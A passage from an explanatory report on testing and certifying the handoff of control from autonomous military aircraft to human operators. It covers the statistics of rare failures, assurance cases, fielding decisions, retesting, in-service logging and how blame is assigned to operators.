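Each overall rate depends on the mix of conditions as well as on the design. To predict the rate in service, the team has to multiply the success rate in each condition by the share of handovers it expects in that condition, then add the results. That mix is hard to predict in a war, because an enemy who learns that counterfeit signals work best will use more of them. It is therefore safer to set a requirement for each serious condition than for the average. Showing a success rate of at least 95 per cent in each of the three conditions would take 59 independent runs per condition, or 177 in total, without a failure.

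Small differences between the trial and operational use can also change the rate sharply when time is short. Mole and colleagues calculated the effect of drivers needing one more second to respond to the silent failures in their study, which is roughly the delay that surprise might add. On their two examples of ordinary British road bends, the car would leave its lane in more than 75 per cent of failures.

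### What no trial can show about rare failures

Showing a 99.9 per cent success rate takes 2,995 independent runs without a failure. The documentation for "reliability", a statistical software package, gives the same figure. Testing how operators handle their first unexpected handoff would therefore take 2,995 different operators, more than many drone forces could supply. To show that fewer than one handoff in a million fails, a team would need about three million runs. At an hour and a half each, those runs would take more than 500 years of continuous use on one simulator.

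No feasible trial with human operators can establish a failure rate as low as one in a million. If 59 runs produce no failures, the design might never fail, or it might fail once in 25 handoffs.

Testing the operator and the fallback separately can reduce the number of runs needed. If 59 operator runs and 299 fallback runs all succeed, testers can be 95 per cent confident in each of two limits: the operator fails at most 5 per cent of the time, and the fallback fails at most 1 per cent of the time when it is needed. If both limits hold, no more than one handoff in 2,000 ends in a loss. Showing that directly would take 5,990 successful runs. This method works only if the fallback runs begin in the situations operators leave behind when they fail, with the same jamming or damage still present. Confidence in the combined figure also falls to about 90 per cent, because either limit could be wrong.

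Simulated operators allow millions of runs, but nobody can check a model's one-in-a-million response against a trial of 24 people.

The military can also collect evidence while a system is in service. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends treating systems that are hard to certify somewhat like trainee doctors. The military would first field the least risky capability under supervision, and have the system work out what it would have done with riskier ones. As the evidence grew, the military could give the system more freedom. The paper also recommends building data recording into the system so that exercises and missions add to the evidence.

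A fleet could record enough handoffs to be useful. For example, 50 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year with a handoff every 20 hours, would record 2,500 handoffs a year. But if an aircraft only calculates when it would have handed over control, without actually doing so, its records can't show how the operator would have responded. Changes to the alert or the software can also make earlier records less relevant.

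DoD suggests plotting failures over time to estimate when a system will be good enough, but warns that most models for making this estimate ignore changes in the environment. If a fleet rarely encounters counterfeit signals in peacetime, its chart could show steady improvement for years but provide almost no evidence about the handoff most likely to fail in a war.

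## Deciding whether the evidence supports fielding

No trial can rule out rare failures, so officials have to decide whether to field a system while some doubt remains. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Department of the Air Force, recommends a standard from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. One condition of trustworthiness is that the people who work with the system will dependably use it correctly, so an aircraft that detects every fault but confuses its operators would not qualify.

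The officials who decide whether to field the system can't read every log, so the test team has to show them which results support which claims. The team can do this with an assurance case. DoD recommends starting with a main claim and dividing it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The team also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and responds to each.

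### A worked assurance case

Suppose the programme makes this claim about the surveillance aircraft:

*After jamming removes the aircraft's satellite position, at least 95 per cent of trained operators will take the right action within 18 seconds of the alert and reach a safe course within another 6 seconds. This applies to software version 4.2, to operators who have practised a handoff in the past 30 days and supervise no more than two aircraft, and to flights at least 30 seconds from forbidden airspace.*

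The claim does not cover counterfeit signals, because the aircraft may not detect them. As a fallback, the aircraft turns away by itself if the operator sends no command within 16 seconds of the alert. The evidence in the table is invented, except for the result for action, which comes from the illustrative trial of 24 operators. That trial ran with the fallback switched off.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Strongest doubt |
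|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** the aircraft detects the loss within 4 seconds | 299 of 299 simulated runs | Enemy jamming resembles the recordings used | Weak jamming may take longer to detect |
| **Alert:** it reaches the station within 2 seconds, and the operator notices it | Link logs from 30 live flights, and eye tracking in the simulator | The link works as well in war as on the test range | The jamming may also slow the link |
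| **Awareness:** the operator knows that the map is false | 9 of 12 operators in a separate simulator session with freezes | These operators resemble those in the main trial | Some operators may turn the right way out of habit |
| **Action:** at least 95 per cent act correctly and recover in time | 18 of 24 unwarned operators, all 18 acting within 16 seconds | Simulator times match live times | The result falls well short of the claim |
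| **Fallback:** the aircraft turns away if the operator does nothing | 299 of 299 simulated runs with the jamming still present | The backup position source is accurate enough | The fallback won't start if the operator turns the wrong way |

The claim fails because only 75 per cent of operators succeeded at the action stage, and the true rate could be as low as 57 per cent. Good results for detection and the alert can't make up for that.

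The fallback might still make the aircraft safe enough for some uses. Suppose four of the six operators who failed sent no command, and the other two turned towards the boundary. The fallback would probably have saved the first four aircraft. It would have treated the other two operators as having taken over, so both aircraft would have crossed the boundary. Two losses in 24 is about 8 per cent, and the true rate could be as high as 24 per cent.

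Engineers could fix this by making the fallback respond to the aircraft's course, whatever the operator has done. If the new fallback also succeeded in 299 runs, including runs that began with a wrong turn, the limits would be 43 per cent for operator failure and 1 per cent for fallback failure. Together, these limits imply a loss in no more than about one handoff in 230, with roughly 90 per cent confidence. The programme could then make a claim about the aircraft and operator together, but it still couldn't claim that operators take over reliably.

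An assurance case takes a lot of work, and DoD warns that confidence in the whole case is hard to calculate. The people who write it usually want the system to pass, so someone outside the programme should write down the doubts about it. The assumptions need the same scrutiny. In a safety supplement, the U.S. Air Force tells analysts to avoid assumptions where possible, and otherwise to make conservative ones and explain them. For the time budget, that means using the slowest plausible detection time instead of the average.

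### Signs of weak evidence

Suppose operators have 18 seconds to take over, and a programme reports that "12 test pilots took over in an average of 7 seconds and rated their awareness 6 out of 7". There could still be serious problems that these results don't show.

| Warning sign | What it may hide | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Averages without the slowest times | Operators who acted too late | Every takeover time, and the share within the budget |
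| Only expert operators | Slower responses by ordinary crews | Results from the units that will use the system |
| Announced failures | The effect of surprise | Each operator's first unexpected handoff |
| Missing runs | Operators who never responded | A count of all runs started, with the reason for each exclusion |
| Confidence surveys in place of measurements | Operators who were sure of a false position | Answers to factual questions, and the log of what operators did |

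If the programme had started with 15 pilots and dropped three who never took over, the success rate would be at most 80 per cent.

A late promise of human supervision is another warning sign. When a programme proposes human oversight to make up for a deficiency in the system, Porter and colleagues recommend extreme scepticism and want the programme to demonstrate that the oversight works. They also warn that complacency takes time to develop, so a short test with new operators is unlikely to reveal it, and they recommend letting units use the system for a long period before the formal test.

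Reviewers should also compare the measures in the report with those in the plan. CNAS recommends that programme offices keep revising their performance measures with testers and operators, which makes sense between trials. But if the team changes a measure after seeing the results, it should report the original one too.

### The possible decisions

The Department of Defense advises programmes to document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. Its *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* calls for eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk from those that remain. A separate instruction sets out which officials may accept that risk.

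| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Accept | Unwarned, typical operators meet every limit in each serious condition, and no major doubt remains |
| Restrict the conditions or the number of vehicles | Operators meet the limits in some conditions, and the unit can reliably stay within them |
| Change the interface | Operators have enough time but miss the alert or misread the display |
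| Add training | Operators have enough time and information but choose the wrong action |
| Rely on the fallback | The fallback works during the same fault, and the mission can tolerate it |
| Reject | Losses remain too likely, and no practical change would reduce them enough |

A programme can combine several of these changes, but each needs its own evidence. For example, keeping the surveillance aircraft 45 seconds from forbidden airspace instead of 30 would extend the time budget from 18 to 33 seconds. If the median for unwarned operators stayed at the 11 seconds assumed earlier, the success rate would rise from 79 to 97 per cent. But if operators slowed down by a quarter of a second for every extra second available, as drivers did, the median would rise to almost 15 seconds and the success rate would be only 91 per cent. The team would have to repeat the trial at the new distance to find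 out how long operators take.

Limiting the number of vehicles per operator works only if the unit has enough operators. If three operators share twelve aircraft, a limit of two each means that half the aircraft stay grounded or, more likely, that someone ignores the limit. The programme should check staffing before it proposes the limit as a solution.

### Why training can't fix a short time budget

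Training is tempting because it needs no redesign. It can also help a great deal, as it did for the airline pilots who practised unpredictable failures. If operators have time to act but trust the false map, similar practice could teach them to check the camera view first.

However, training doesn't make the aircraft detect the fault sooner, speed up the data link or tighten the turn. For 95 per cent of operators to act within 18 seconds, training would have to cut the median response time from 11 to 6.7 seconds, assuming the same relative spread of times. If they had only 6 seconds, the median would have to be 2.2 seconds, which is faster than the average in driving experiments, where the task was often simpler.

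The benefit of training fades as skills decay and trained operators leave, while a better detector or a wider safety margin keeps working without practice. The U.S. Air Force supplement requires analysts to follow the order of precedence in MIL-STD-882E, which puts design changes first and training and procedures last. If operators have too little time to take over, the programme should give them more time or automate the response, then train them for what remains.

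### Certifying one task at a time

DoD's guidebook describes task-based certification as an alternative to a single verdict on the whole system. Evaluators test whether the system can perform particular mission tasks, much as instructors qualify people step by step. They divide each task into smaller ones, set measures such as accuracy and time to completion, and test the system in realistic scenarios. They can then certify the system only for the tasks that have enough evidence.

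Evaluators might first certify the surveillance aircraft to patrol far from forbidden airspace, with one aircraft per operator. A late takeover there would mean losing some video but not the aircraft. The next certificate could cover flights near the boundary, once the new fallback had passed its tests, and a later one could allow two aircraft per operator. Evaluators would not certify the aircraft for areas where they expected counterfeit signals. Each certificate should state the operator's required training and recent practice as well as the software version, because the evidence covers the operators and the machine together.

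Separate certificates can leave gaps between tasks. An operator who can handle navigation loss on one aircraft and an engine fault on another might still fail when both happen at once, so that combination needs its own test. DoD also warns that evaluators' judgements of complex decisions can be subjective, that realistic scenarios take time and money, and that the method assumes the system will keep improving.

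Porter and colleagues apply their staged approach to an autonomous fighter, which would begin with reconnaissance only and record what it would have done if allowed to do more. If those records looked sound, the military could then allow electronic attacks, with a person approving each one. That step adds a handoff, so evaluators would have to test whether the person can recognise a bad request in the time available.

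The National Academies encourage Air Force leaders to "field to learn", giving users a system after rigorous initial testing and improving it from their feedback. They also recommend leaning towards caution until the Air Force has more experience with AI. For handoffs, learning in the field is reasonable when a late takeover wastes a flight, but much harder to defend when one could kill someone.

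### What should trigger a retest

A certificate becomes less reliable as conditions move away from those it covers. DoD's operational testing manual requires programme managers to set criteria that trigger more testing after fielding. The overall test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that may require further testing. When developers retrain an AI model, the test plan must identify which tests to repeat.

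| Change | How it could affect a handoff | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The alert comes later, or the fallback behaves differently | Rerun the automated tests, and repeat operator trials if timing, displays or control changed |
| New mission | The boundary is closer, the link is slower or shifts are longer | Recalculate the time budget and test the hardest new case |
| New operators | They have different experience or training | Give a sample of them an unexpected handoff |
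| Skill loss | Operators respond more slowly or forget the procedure | Run unannounced simulator handoffs at set intervals |
| New enemy tactics | The aircraft misses a new form of interference | Replay the interference to the detector, then to operators |

Repeating the full trial after every update would be impractical. DoD recommends code isolation, in which developers keep safety-critical software separate so that changes elsewhere need less testing. For handoffs, the safety-critical software has to include anything that affects what the operator sees. A developer might class a new map colour scheme as a minor change, but it could make the warning about a false position harder to notice.

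DoD recommends continuously assessing operators' proficiency to catch skill loss, but it doesn't say how often. A programme can find an interval by testing comparable groups of operators 30, 60 and 90 days after their last practice. If operators meet the requirement at 30 days but not at 60, they should practise at least every 30 days.

Porter and colleagues suggest tiered checks for systems that keep learning after fielding. Units would run simple checks regularly, an expert would run more detailed ones less often, and the programme would formally test upgrades. Operators could follow a similar schedule, with short drills in the unit and less frequent trials run by outside evaluators.

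### What to log in service

For every handoff, the system should record the same times, distances and changes of control as in the simulator trial, along with:

- any use of the fallback
- the software version, link delay and number of aircraft under supervision
- how long the operator had been on shift, and the date of their last practice

The log should also include needless alerts and takeovers that operators started without an alert. Porter and colleagues want systems to record their intermediate processing as well as their inputs and actions, so that engineers can trace where an error began. They also observe that military users often leave equipment behind, switch it off or ignore it, whatever the official plan for its use. If the log shows that operators routinely disable the automation, the trial no longer represents real use.

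The programme should decide in advance how many failed handoffs will trigger a review. If 5 per cent of handoffs fail, as the original claim allowed, five or more failures in 40 handoffs would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. Five failures would be a reasonable trigger, though any loss of an aircraft should start an investigation immediately. Since dangerous faults may be rare, DoD also recommends testing fielded systems in realistic scenarios, with "red teams" that play the enemy. It acknowledges that these tests can disrupt operations.

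### When the operator takes the blame

Good logs can show why a handoff failed, but investigators can also use them to blame the operator. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people often assign responsibility to the nearest human even when that person had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

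One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a blockage in filters that had caused recurring problems, which managers had ignored. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room gave operators incorrect information about the water level. They thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that would have helped. News coverage still focused on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

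The objection to a nominal handoff in autonomous weapons and vehicles is that it can shift blame to the operator. A system that returns control two seconds before a crash has technically put a person in charge. The manufacturer can say that the operator had control at impact, although nobody could have prevented the crash.

Holding an operator responsible can be fair if the operator had the authority, information and time to act, and if tests have shown that ordinary operators can succeed in those conditions. Authority means that the operator's commands worked. Porter and colleagues note that a human who is present can still lack meaningful control because the workload is too high, or so low that attention has lapsed.

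By that standard, the pilot at Kanoya had little chance once the link returned, because the stall was four seconds away. Whether the crew should have matched the throttle earlier depends on whether typical crews could have done so in the 15 seconds the link was down. The Uber crash in Tempe is harder to judge. The alarm came far too late, which supports Elish's argument, but an attentive operator would probably not have needed it. The operator and the company can both bear responsibility.

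Even a good test record doesn't show that an operator who failed was careless. If operators succeed in 95 per cent of handoffs, about 125 of a fleet's 2,500 handoffs a year can be expected to fail, including some by people who did everything they reasonably could. The official who approved the system accepted that rate. The fielding decision should therefore state the expected number of failures and name that official, so that investigators can examine the decision as well as the operator's actions.
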